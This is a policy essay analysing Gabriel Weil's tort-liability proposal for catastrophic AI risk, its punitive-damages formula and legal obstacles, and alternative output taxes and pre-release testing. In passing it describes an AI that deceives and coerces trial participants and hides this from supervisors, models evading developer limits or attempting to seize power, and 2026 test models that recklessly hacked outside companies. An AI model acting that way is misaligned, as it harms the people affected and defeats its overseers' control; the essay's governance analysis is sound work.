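In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil of Touro University proposes punitive damages for accidents that an AI developer can pay for but that could easily have been catastrophes. Like the raised awards for small chemical accidents, these damages would make up for what the developer couldn't pay after a large accident. Courts would collect the money after the smaller accidents, whereas a government that insured developers against disasters would collect premiums in advance.

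*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) sets out his usual example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but whoever deployed the system probably couldn't have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way.

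### Why ordinary damages are not enough

Besides human extinction, Weil is concerned with disasters that would stop the courts from working or bankrupt the company responsible. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an accident that kills a million people.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Weil said that insurance policies seem to top out at around $10 billion, although his paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let developers raise it by showing they could insure for more. Ordinary damages would cover harm up to the limit, and punitive damages would cover the risk of anything larger.

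Weil also wants developers to be strictly liable, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers are. Under a negligence rule, the court must know which precautions to require, and Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. He adds that courts in negligence cases usually ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that followed standard practice might therefore owe nothing, even if it should have delayed the release.

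### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from training and deploying the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
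- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of these elasticities across all the payable harms.

The first fraction divides N among plaintiffs according to how badly the system hurt them. The second gives more weight to accidents whose precautions would also help prevent a catastrophe.

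N is the hardest term to estimate. Weil suggests testing how likely it is that a system could cause a particular catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. If those chances were 20% and 0.5%, the chance of the catastrophe would be 0.1%. Adding up the expected harm from every catastrophe the evaluators considered would give a minimum for N, since they might have missed others.

The estimate should reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. By the time of the trial, the accident will have shown that the system was more dangerous than it seemed, and the developer will probably have withdrawn it, making it less likely to cause a catastrophe. Weil would have the court ignore both developments when it estimates N, although the way the system failed may help show what the developer should have known.

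### A gap in the worked example

In Weil's example, 100 participants in the clinical trial each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensatory damages.

This calculation divides N by the $10 million of harm that occurred, but the formula defines CT as expected harm. The difference matters if the accident was unlikely. Suppose the developer had foreseen a 10% chance of harming the participants. An award of $2 billion would cost it only $200 million in expectation, a tenth of the risk it had created. If CT is instead the expected harm of $1 million (10% of $10 million), the total award is $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant, and the expected payment is $2 billion.

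Weil defines CT as expected harm but then treats it as actual harm, saying that a court would mainly have to estimate how much harm the system had done. Using actual harm gives smaller awards, but it leaves a developer underdeterred unless a payable accident is almost certain. The calculations below use expected harm.

### The award for the hypothetical developer

The hypothetical developer has $200 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. It would leave $9.8 trillion of that harm unpaid, so N is $9.8 billion a year. Suppose it also has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm to a single plaintiff. CP is then $1 billion and CT is $100 million. Because there is only one kind of payable accident, the elasticities cancel out, and the punitive damages are $98 billion.

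The developer could pay that, though it would lose nearly half its assets. If the chance of a payable accident were 1%, the award would have to be $980 billion, which the developer could not pay.

| Yearly chance of a payable accident | Punitive damages needed | Share of expected catastrophic harm that the developer bears | Yearly saving from halving the catastrophic risk alone |
|---|---|---|---|
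| 0 | None possible | 2% | $0.1 billion |
| 0.1% | $9,800 billion | 4% | $0.1 billion |
| 1% | $980 billion | 22% | $0.1 billion |
| 5% | $196 billion | 100% | $5 billion |
| 10% | $98 billion | 100% | $5 billion |

At 1%, the developer bears eleven times as much of the risk as it would under ordinary liability. That gives it more reason to stay out of the business, but little more reason to make a catastrophe less likely. If the developer halved the catastrophic risk, the correct award would fall from $980 billion to $490 billion, and either amount would bankrupt it. It would gain more from precautions that also prevented accidents whose damages it could pay.

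The proposal therefore works fully only if payable accidents are common enough compared with catastrophes. By Weil's rule of thumb, if there are 1,000 payable accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the most that a developer could pay or insure. If there are only ten, they can't cover the most extreme risks. The hypothetical catastrophe would do 50 times as much harm as the developer could pay for, so punitive damages could cover it only if there were about 50 payable accidents for each such catastrophe.

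Poorer developers fall further short. A developer with $1 billion in assets that published an open-weight model with the same catastrophic risk would create about $10 billion of expected harm a year. Even if it were certain to have a payable accident every year, it could pay at most $1 billion a year in damages, a tenth of that harm.

### How the weights affect precautions

Suppose the hypothetical developer could have two kinds of accident that it can afford to pay for, each with a 5% yearly chance of doing $1 billion of harm. In the first, a model gives bad financial advice. Precautions that halve the chance of this reduce the catastrophic risk by 10%, so the elasticity is 0.2. In the second, a model works around limits set by its developer. Precautions that halve the chance of this also halve the catastrophic risk, so the elasticity is 1. The average elasticity is 0.6, and the formula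 gives punitive damages of about $33 billion for bad advice and $163 billion for evading limits. Expected punitive damages still total $9.8 billion a year.

The weights matter when a court can't tell how careful a developer was and uses the same N and CT for everyone, as the table assumes. If courts could measure N exactly for each developer, the weights would add nothing, because any precaution that lowered N would already lower the award. The table leaves out the harm from the small accidents themselves.

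| Yearly benefit of halving one kind of accident | Bad advice | Evading limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in expected catastrophic harm | $1.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Developer's saving with weighted awards | $0.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Developer's saving with equal awards of $98 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.6 billion |

With equal awards, the developer would spend too much on preventing bad advice and too little on keeping its models within their limits. The weights bring both incentives close to the right level, but they only divide N between accidents. If every payable accident had an elasticity of 0.01, the ratio EP/EA would still be 1 and the developer would still owe the full amount, even though preventing those accidents would do almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

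### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his proposal doesn't work for catastrophes that are unlikely to be accompanied by "warning shots", his term for accidents whose damages the developer could pay. Trout doubts that courts would find many accidents linked to uninsurable risks. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do terrible damage before anyone noticed a problem.

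Weil replied that even a dangerous system might try to seize power and fail, hurting some people before its operators shut it down. It might also have narrow goals and no reason to avoid being caught afterwards. And even if one system was unlikely to cause a smaller accident first, a slightly different version might, and the developer couldn't be sure which it had built. But he accepted that some kinds of failure might have no smaller counterpart, and said he didn't know how common they were.

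He also points out that the threat works even if courts have never made such an award, as long as developers expect them to. This answers the worry that there is no precedent yet, but developers would still have to think an accident with damages they could pay was reasonably likely.

Engineered pandemics are a particular difficulty because a clear warning may leave nobody with an injury to sue for. For example, the police might arrest a terrorist who has used a model to design a virus but has not released it. If warnings turned out to be rare, Weil would consider other policies, including requiring a regulator to approve AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

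### Preventing small accidents but not large ones

If each accident a developer can pay for might cost it $98 billion, the developer has a strong reason to eliminate such accidents. Weil said on AXRP that he worries companies might do this without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

The formula prevents this up to a point. If the hypothetical developer cuts its chance of a payable accident from 10% to 5% and changes nothing else, CT halves and the award doubles to $196 billion, so its expected punitive damages stay the same. If it cuts the chance to 1%, however, the award should rise to $980 billion, but the developer can lose only $200 billion. Its expected payment falls from $9.8 billion a year to $2 billion, although a catastrophe is as likely as before. If courts used the harm actually done for CT, even the cut to 5% would reduce the expected payment.

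A developer might also try to keep accidents out of court. Weil has suggested sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would avoid giving a few plaintiffs enormous sums. But this would make private settlements more attractive. If a plaintiff could keep only a tenth of a $98 billion award, both sides would be better off settling for $20 billion, and the developer would avoid paying most of the award. To prevent this, the law would have to give the fund a share of settlements too, or require a judge to approve them.

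Mandatory reporting would make accidents harder to hide. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher, the act does not let private parties sue over violations.

### Estimating very small probabilities

A jury would have to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe was, say, 0.1% or 0.01%, and the award would be ten times larger at the higher estimate. Trout expects such estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely from case to case.

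Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of its size, and that a regulator who writes safety rules must also work out which precautions to require. He adds that a jury decides later than a regulator, after seeing how a particular system failed, and can hear experts from both sides. Individual juries can also be wrong, as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low.

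The last reply fails when awards approach the developer's payment limit, because random errors in awards then lead to systematic underpayment. Suppose the correct award is $98 billion, but one jury in five would award $450 billion and the other four would award $10 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer can pay at most $200 billion, so it pays only $48 billion on average.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a version that left juries less discretion. It used a list of ways AI could kill everyone, and punitive damages would rise by a fixed formula with each item an accident matched. Weil considers this arbitrary, partly because it counts every item equally and many are matters of degree. But he thinks a legislature could write a formula into law if researchers found one that tracked the risk well and that juries could apply.

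Trout also doubts that uncertain awards would make developers more careful, since they might see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety. The hypothetical numbers support this worry. Suppose the developer could halve a $98 billion award by spending $1 billion on its defence. It would need the lawyers only after an accident, so on average they would cost $0.1 billion a year and save $4.9 billion. A precaution that halved the catastrophic risk would save about as much, but the developer would have to pay for it every year.

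Trout prefers charging developers a fee for government indemnity on each training run. If the hypothetical developer did one training run a year, and that run created all of its yearly risk, it would pay $9.8 billion every year instead of $98 billion in one year out of ten. The fee would also give developers a more direct signal of which risks to reduce. For developers that ignore or underestimate the threat, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer would then have to estimate the risk before a developer could deploy a model. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that when a risk is rare and comes from a new technology, insurers will remain very uncertain of its probability for some time.

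### Limits in American law

American courts generally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Under Weil's proposal, courts would have to award them even when a developer had taken reasonable care. He argues that the requirement makes no sense if the purpose is deterrence, because ordinary damages can be too low whatever the defendant's state of mind. The economists Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument about injurers who escape suit, and courts did not adopt it. Weil therefore thinks courts are unlikely to change the rule. State legislatures could change it, but they have almost always changed tort law to limit liability.

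Since the 1990s, the Supreme Court has read the US Constitution's ban on states taking property without due process as a further limit on punitive damages. Four of its cases matter most here.

| Case | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | Upheld |
| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | Not needed for the rule discussed here | Not needed for the rule discussed here | Set out three tests for excessive awards |
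| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | Struck down |
| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | Sent back to the state court |

The first case helps Weil the most. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), an oil and gas company had used a worthless deed to try to win back royalties it had agreed to pay. The court upheld punitive damages of more than 500 times the actual harm, and the leading opinion relied partly on the millions of dollars the scheme had put at stake. A court may therefore consider harm that could have happened but didn't.

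Under the *BMW* tests, a court considers how reprehensible the conduct was, whether the award bears a reasonable relationship to the harm, and how it compares with other penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm*, the court added that few awards will be constitutional if their ratio to compensation exceeds single digits, according to an article from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation. With a limit of nine to one, the hypothetical developer would owe at most $9 billion in punitive damages for a $1 billion accident. If the chance of an accident were 10% a year, it would expect to pay $0.9 billion a year in punitive damages, less than a tenth of what the proposal requires.

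*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle. A smoker's widow sued a cigarette company, and her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers the company had harmed. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also said that "potential harm" in earlier cases such as *TXO* meant potential harm to the plaintiff.

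Almost none of the victims of an AI catastrophe would be parties to a lawsuit over a small accident. If a court counted only the danger to the plaintiff, and valued a life at the $10 million that American regulators use, a 0.1% chance of death would add $10,000 to the award. The jury could still treat the risk to everyone else as evidence that the developer's conduct was especially bad, but it couldn't add that expected harm to the award.

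A court might treat Weil's proposal differently from the damages in *Philip Morris* because an AI developer would pay for creating a risk, not for injuring particular strangers. The court in *Philip Morris* reasoned partly that a company can't defend itself against the claims of people who aren't there, whereas a developer could dispute the size of the risk at trial. But the court also objected to making juries speculate about how many other victims there were and how badly they were hurt, and juries would have to speculate much more about a catastrophe that never happened.

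Weil suggests that a statute could solve part of the problem by warning developers in advance. The Supreme Court has held that defendants should have fair notice of how severe a penalty may be, a principle it repeated in *State Farm Mut Auto Ins Co v Campbell*. But courts might still strike down the statute, because advance notice would not remove the rule against punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Trout's objection that the proposal may violate due process is therefore strong.

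### Bills since 2025

The description of Weil's February 2026 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, still lists the main parts of his proposal: strict liability, insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Legislators have taken up only strict liability.

He publicly supported S 358, a 2025 Rhode Island bill on harm to people who don't use a developer's models. A new version, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would make a developer liable, however careful it was, when its system does something that would be negligent, wrongful or criminal if a person did it. The rule would not apply if a user or a company that modified the system had intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. A developer could also defend itself by showing that the system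 had met the standard of care for humans doing the same work. The bill went to a committee on 27 February 2026, and BillTrack50's page on *RI H8052* lists no later step.

New York's proposed *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is similar but covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing. It has been with an Assembly committee since January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833*. Neither bill requires insurance or provides for punitive damages based on uninsurable risk, so the hypothetical developer would still bear only 2% of the expected harm from a catastrophe.

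### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers disclosed that models they were testing had entered outside companies' computer systems. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The tests were meant to be simulations, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

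The harm from a break-in of this kind would include the cost of investigating it, repairing systems and dealing with any exposed data. A large developer could easily pay for that. Victims might not need strict liability, because mistakenly connecting a test to the internet is a specific error that a negligence case can identify.

A court could most plausibly link these incidents to the larger risk of a model attacking systems that many people depend on, such as a power grid or a hospital network, because the same recklessness could cause both. The link to a model deliberately escaping human control is weaker, since the models in these incidents didn't conceal anything, unlike the system in Weil's clinical trial. The link to a terrorist using a model to start a pandemic is almost nonexistent. Better isolation of tests wouldn't prevent that, so the elasticity would be close to zero.

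Even for cyberattacks, the elasticity depends on which precaution the court considers. The easiest is probably to check that a test is cut off from the internet, which would prevent break-ins during testing but not after a model's release. Training models to stop when a target might be real would help in both situations, but it is harder. If developers would respond to liability mainly by isolating their tests, the formula gives a smaller award.

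Suppose a break-in cost its victim $5 million, the developer could have expected one such accident during its tests, and the larger risk was a cyberattack that would leave $1 trillion of uncompensated harm. If the court put the chance of that attack at one in a million, punitive damages would be $1 million. At one in ten thousand, they would be $100 million, or 20 times the compensation, which is probably too much under *State Farm*. A jury would have little evidence from the incidents for choosing between these figures.

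At least three developers had accidents small enough to pay for from this kind of failure within a few months, which suggests that such accidents may be fairly common. That supports applying Weil's proposal to cyberattacks by AI systems, but not to pandemics. To win punitive damages under current law, victims would have to show that the company itself had been malicious or reckless, and reckless behaviour by its model would not be enough. The first developer to make the mistake could say that it was an accident, but a developer that ran similar tests after the first disclosures without checking its own setup would find that harder to argue.

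## What would an output tax on AI developers achieve?

Unlike punitive damages, an output tax would charge a developer for catastrophic risk even if no smaller accident had occurred. The hypothetical developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Liability alone would leave an expected $9.8 billion a year unpaid, so the tax would have to raise that amount.

AI developers often charge customers by the token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose the developer's models process 10¹⁶ tokens a year for customers. That is 10 billion lots of a million tokens, so a tax of about $0.98 per million tokens would raise $9.8 billion. If the developer's revenue matched Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the tax would take about 14% of it.

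The right rate is proportional to the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate reliably.

| Yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | Expected harm left unpaid | Tax per million tokens | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.098 billion | $0.01 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | $0.98 billion | $0.10 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | $9.8 billion | $0.98 | 14% |
| 1% | $98 billion | $9.80 | 144% |

At 0.001%, customers would hardly notice the tax. At 1%, it would exceed everything the developer earns, so it would amount to a ban unless customers would pay far more. The rate also has to change with volume. If the developer sold ten times as many tokens and the yearly risk stayed the same, $0.98 would be ten times too high.

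### How much a token tax would reduce the risk

If the developer passes the whole tax on to its customers, and a 1% rise in price leads them to use about 1% fewer tokens, use would fall by about an eighth. If the chance of a catastrophe is proportional to use, expected harm would then fall from $10 billion a year to about $8.7 billion. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a corrective tax often reduces a harmful activity by raising prices. They are responding to critics of AI taxes, who sometimes object that customers would end up paying.

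A precaution that halved the risk would prevent about four times as much expected harm, but the developer would still pay $0.98 per million tokens even if it took the precaution. The tax therefore has the weakness Shavell found in any uniform tax that doesn't account for the level of care.

A flat rate also taxes safe and dangerous models equally. Suppose nine tenths of the developer's tokens come from a small, cheap model that could not cause a catastrophe, and the rest come from its most capable model, which could. The developer would pay $8.8 billion a year in tax on the small model and only $1 billion on the capable one. If the small model sold for $0.20 per million tokens, the tax would be nearly five times its price, and customers might switch to the capable model. A tax of $9.80 per million tokens on the capable model alone would raise the same amount and discourage use of the dangerous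 model, but the tax office would have to know which model was dangerous.

### Tokens, revenue, compute or releases

A government could also tax something other than tokens. The table compares four possible tax bases.

| Tax base | How easy it is to measure | How closely it follows expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | Fairly hard, because the seller controls the count | Follows how much customers use a model, but not how dangerous it is |
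| Revenue | Easiest, because companies already report it | Follows what customers pay, and leaves out free use |
| Training compute | Fairly easy for large training runs | Follows capability roughly, until training becomes more efficient |
| Model releases | Easy to count once the law defines a new model | Follows the risk of making a capability available, if the fee reflects the model |

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) explain why tokens are hard to tax in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also varies between languages. Only the company that provides a model can see everything the model generates, including any hidden reasoning it produces before it answers. A company could under-report its tokens or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sold.

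Irwin and colleagues propose a three-stage audit. The cloud company that runs the model would first check the reported count against its own records. If that failed, it would apply a standard charge based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model had generated its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do the first two reliably, so for now the tax would depend on the third, which companies are likely to resist because it exposes their trade secrets.

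They would also tax only final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. This exemption suits their aim of replacing lost tax revenue without discouraging investment. It makes little sense for a tax aimed at accidents, because a model that damages a hospital's computer system does the same harm whether a patient or the hospital paid for it.

A tax on revenue is simpler to audit, but a higher price doesn't mean a model is more dangerous. A developer that gave away a risky model to win market share would owe nothing. One that charged more to cover heavy spending on safety would owe extra tax.

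Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to build a model. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order both used it as a rough measure of capability and risk. A tax on compute could reach models that developers never sell. But a developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with half the calculations would pay half the tax. A compute tax would also raise the cost of training a model to behave safely. Faivre and Cen add that a tax on every kind of training could discourage companies from adapting existing models to their own needs, and that a tax starting at a fixed threshold would encourage developers to stay just below it.

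A fee for each release matches the risk most closely if most of the danger comes from making a new capability available at all. Faivre and Cen argue for taxing the activity itself, early in the supply chain, if the harm is hard to reverse, such as when a developer releases a powerful model without safeguards. But it is hard to decide what counts as a new model. Developers could reduce their fees by calling a major improvement an update, or by saving up several improvements for one release.

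A government could combine two of these taxes. If half the hypothetical developer's risk came from having the model available and half from how much customers used it, a yearly fee of $4.9 billion and a tax of $0.49 per million tokens would cover both. The developer would then have a reason to consider whether the model was worth offering, and customers would pay for the risk their use added.

Profits would be a poor tax base for now. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits as one response to the risks of large models, but acknowledge that such taxes would not distinguish harmful uses from beneficial ones. Profit taxes would also miss some of the most important developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, according to Ramzanali (2026) in *34 Ways to Tax AI*.

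### Risks that come without taxed output

A developer can create serious risks without selling any tokens. It may use a model internally to write code or run experiments, and a mistake in that work could release the model or damage outside systems. The models that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 were undergoing tests, so their developers would have owed no token tax on that activity. A compute tax could cover both internal use and testing, but it would then discourage testing, which usually makes models safer.

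Thieves who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would not pay tax on its output. The developer can make theft less likely by spending more on security, but doing so would not lower its token tax.

Open-weight models create a similar gap, because their publishers sell no tokens and users can run the models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues describe this as a central problem for their audit, and suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and ways to monitor how owners use them. Even with a perfect register, only the user would pay the tax, although the publisher decided to release the model.

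A government could charge the publisher a release fee, but the publisher might not be able to pay it. For the open-weight publisher with $1 billion in assets, one year's expected harm is $10 billion, so a fee equal to that harm would prevent publication, however useful the model was.

These gaps affect the rate. If only 40% of the hypothetical developer's risk came from the tokens it sold, the right token tax would be about $0.39 per million. Charging the full $0.98 would raise enough money, but it would tax sales for more risk than they created, giving the developer a reason to keep its most capable models for its own use.

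A tax could cover some harms that liability does not. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model from which Chinese developers learn, which pressures OpenAI to move faster and take less care. If OpenAI's next system then caused an accident, no court would hold Meta responsible. A release fee could in principle include the cost of speeding up the race, because the government would not have to trace a particular accident to Meta. But the government would have to estimate an effect that is even harder to measure than the direct risk, and Weil suggests regulating open models directly instead.

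National borders also limit what the tax could achieve. Irwin and colleagues would charge it where customers use the tokens, so developers could not avoid it by moving their data centres. But one country's tax would not restrain sales elsewhere, and a catastrophe that began elsewhere could cross borders. Small countries might also face retaliation, since the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its companies' digital services.

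### Testing before release

The most important decision about a new and poorly understood model may be whether to release it, and after how much testing. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares liability with other policies for this decision. In the paper's model, a developer chooses how novel its algorithm should be, and more novel algorithms have less certain effects on other people. In the first of two periods, the developer either releases the algorithm to everyone or tests it on a small group. By the second period, everyone knows how harmful the algorithm is, and the developer decides whether to sell it.

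Suppose a product would earn 100 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it would do 2,000 of harm in each period it was on general sale. A small test in the first period earns almost nothing but reveals whether the product is harmful. If the developer releases the product immediately, the expected harm in the first period is 200, against earnings of 100. Even if the developer then withdrew a harmful product, society would lose 10 on average over the two periods. If the developer tests first and releases the product only if it is harmless, society gains 90 on average.

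A developer that must pay for all the harm, and can afford to, faces these same figures and chooses the test. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that full liability also leads the developer to choose the right degree of novelty, so no other policy is needed.

Liability works less well if the developer can lose only its revenue. In the example, the developer has a 10% chance of losing 100, so it expects to pay 10 and keep 90 from the first period, and it releases the product immediately. It also has a reason to build something too novel, because it keeps the profits if the algorithm turns out well and doesn't pay for most of the harm if it turns out badly.

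The payment limit stops mattering once the harm is known. Selling a harmful product again would cost the developer all its revenue in damages. The developer would also suffer a little of the harm itself, like everyone else in the model, so it withdraws the product. Compulsory testing therefore solves the problem in the first period, and liability solves it in the second. Without liability, the developer might sell the product even after a test showed it was harmful.

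The combination loses some benefit when a product is probably safe. If the chance of harm is only 2%, releasing the product immediately would gain society 60 in the first period, but compulsory testing prevents that gain. Guerreiro and colleagues regard this loss as small because a test usually takes up only a small part of a product's life.

The result is less encouraging for catastrophes, because it holds only if the test shows how harmful the product is. Suppose a product passes its test but still has a 1% chance of doing 20,000 of harm. Its expected harm is 200, twice the 100 it earns. If damages are capped at revenue, the developer expects to pay only 1, so it releases the product. A brief test on a few people could easily miss a danger that appears once in a thousand years of use. Later versions of the model allow for uncertainty that remains after testing. In the March 2025 version,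 Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) find that damages capped at revenue then fail in both periods.

### When developers think the risk is lower

The March 2025 version also allows the developer and the rest of society to disagree about the risk. It assumes that developers are at least as optimistic as everyone else and that the regulator can't observe their beliefs. This weakens liability even if developers can pay all the damages. In the first example, society thinks the chance of harm is 10%. A developer that thinks it is 2% expects to pay 40 in damages, so it releases a product that earns 100. If the developer is certain that the product is safe, no threat of damages will stop it.

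A charge set beforehand avoids this problem because the regulator's estimate determines what the developer owes. The optimistic developer would owe 200 before releasing the product, so it would not release it. In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues already found that such charges could work when developers can't pay for all the harm, whereas charges for realised harm were not enough. But they thought the right charges would be too complicated to use in practice.

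An optimistic developer, however, wants a larger test than is best for society, because it expects good results and so values them more. Suppose a test on 10,000 people would certainly reveal the risk, and the chance that a smaller test reveals it rises in proportion to the square root of the test's size. The developer loses $1,000 on each participant, including a charge for the expected harm. If learning the risk is worth $4 million to society, the best test has 400 participants. A developer who thinks it is worth $6 million would choose 900.

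A surcharge of $500 per participant would reduce this developer's test to 400 participants. But a less optimistic developer, who values the answer at $5 million and would otherwise have chosen 625 participants, would test only 278 under the same surcharge. To get both tests to the right size, the regulator would have to charge each developer according to its beliefs. Developers could then lower their bills by pretending to be more worried than they were.

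A limit of 400 participants works for both, since each would like a test at least that large. This is why Guerreiro and colleagues find that staged approval does better than a tax. The regulator first either allows immediate release or sets the size of a test, then uses the test results to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes or how much money the developer has. The latest version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), keeps these conclusions.

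Two of the model's assumptions limit what the result implies about output taxes in general. The first is that the tax is a constant amount per user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax that took all of a developer's revenue if the developer departed from the approved plan would do as well as approval. The second is that customers are identical, so a product is worth selling either to everyone or to nobody. Where some uses are worth far more than others, a tax can discourage the least valuable uses and leave the rest, as in the two-firm example based on Marette and colleagues.

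The 2025 version also takes the algorithm as given, which is partly why approval reaches the ideal outcome there. In the 2023 and 2024 versions, approval alone fell short because developers chose to build algorithms that were too novel. The model also measures success by society's beliefs. If the developer is optimistic because it knows more than the regulator, the regulator will hold back products it should have approved.

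For catastrophic risks, the more serious problem is that the harm from a test depends on how many people take part. The models involved in the 2026 incidents had no customers when they entered outside systems. A regulator following this policy would need to control both how a developer isolates its tests and how many people may use the model.

Governments already use parts of this approach. Guerreiro and colleagues note that in 2015 the British financial regulator began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and that more than 50 other regulators have copied it. The EU's AI Act provides for similar supervised testing before companies release AI systems, although The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that critics doubt how well this testing will work. A bill that Representative Pramila Jayapal announced before the November 2026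 midterm elections goes further. It would require AI companies to have their models tested and approved by the government before release, and would make the companies more liable for harm, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. Liability would still matter under such a system, because a developer learns more about its model after approval and can change how it runs the model.

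### Can a government set the rate?

Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be hard to design, and compares it with a carbon tax. A government can put a price on carbon dioxide because a tonne adds about the same amount to climate change wherever it comes from, but tracing a particular flood to a particular factory's emissions is nearly impossible. With AI, he expects it to be hard to tell how much risk a developer adds by training a larger model or skipping a test, but he expects that victims will often be able to trace an accident to a particular system, so he prefers liability.

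The objection is strong against a flat token tax, which would charge the same for a million tokens from a translation tool as for a million tokens from a model that could help design a virus. It is weaker as an argument for relying on liability alone. Weil's own plan for punitive damages requires a court to estimate the same small probabilities, although only after an accident has provided some evidence. Tracing accidents to a developer also does little to deter them if they would bankrupt the developer. The hypothetical developer would bear only 2% of the expected harm even if every victim could prove their case.

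A rough tax can be better than none. If demand falls linearly as the price rises, harm is proportional to use, and the price otherwise reflects society's costs and benefits, a tax does more good than harm as long as it is less than twice the expected harm per unit. A tax of $0.98 per million tokens would meet that condition if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were above about 0.05%, and a tax of $0.10 would meet it if the chance were above about 0.005%. A cautious government could start with the lower rate, though if the true chance were 0.1%, that rate would remove only about a tenth of the excess use.

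The best reply to Weil is to tie the tax rate to precautions that an inspector can check. Suppose a precaution costs the hypothetical developer $1 billion a year and halves the risk. If taking it earned a discount of $0.10 per million tokens, the developer would save $1 billion in tax and $0.1 billion in expected damages, so it would take the precaution. The government would only need to be confident that the chance of a catastrophe was above 0.02%, not whether it was 0.1% or 1%, because halving a 0.02% chance would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, which equals the cost of the precaution.

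Developers would have to prove that they qualified for the discount, so the tax office wouldn't have to discover every careless practice itself. The office could offer separate discounts for securing a model's weights, isolating tests from the internet, or letting outside experts try to defeat a model's safeguards. Some of these precautions would reduce risks that arise even without taxed output, though the discount would apply to the tokens the developer sold.

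However, developers might learn to pass the inspection without making their models safer. Faivre and Cen, who discuss tax exemptions for systems that do well on safety tests, warn that officials would have to choose the tests carefully, keep updating them and watch for manipulation. If the hypothetical developer could spend $50 million training its model to pass a particular test, it would save $1 billion in tax without reducing the risk. Discounts for physical measures, such as disconnecting a test from the internet, are harder to game than discounts for a good score.

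A list of approved precautions also does little to reward new ones. Weil argues that developers need a reason to look for better safety methods. Strict liability gives them one, up to the amount they can pay, which is another reason to keep it alongside a tax. The government could add discounts for new methods as researchers tested them, but a developer that invented a method would have to wait for the discount.

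### The taxes that governments are considering

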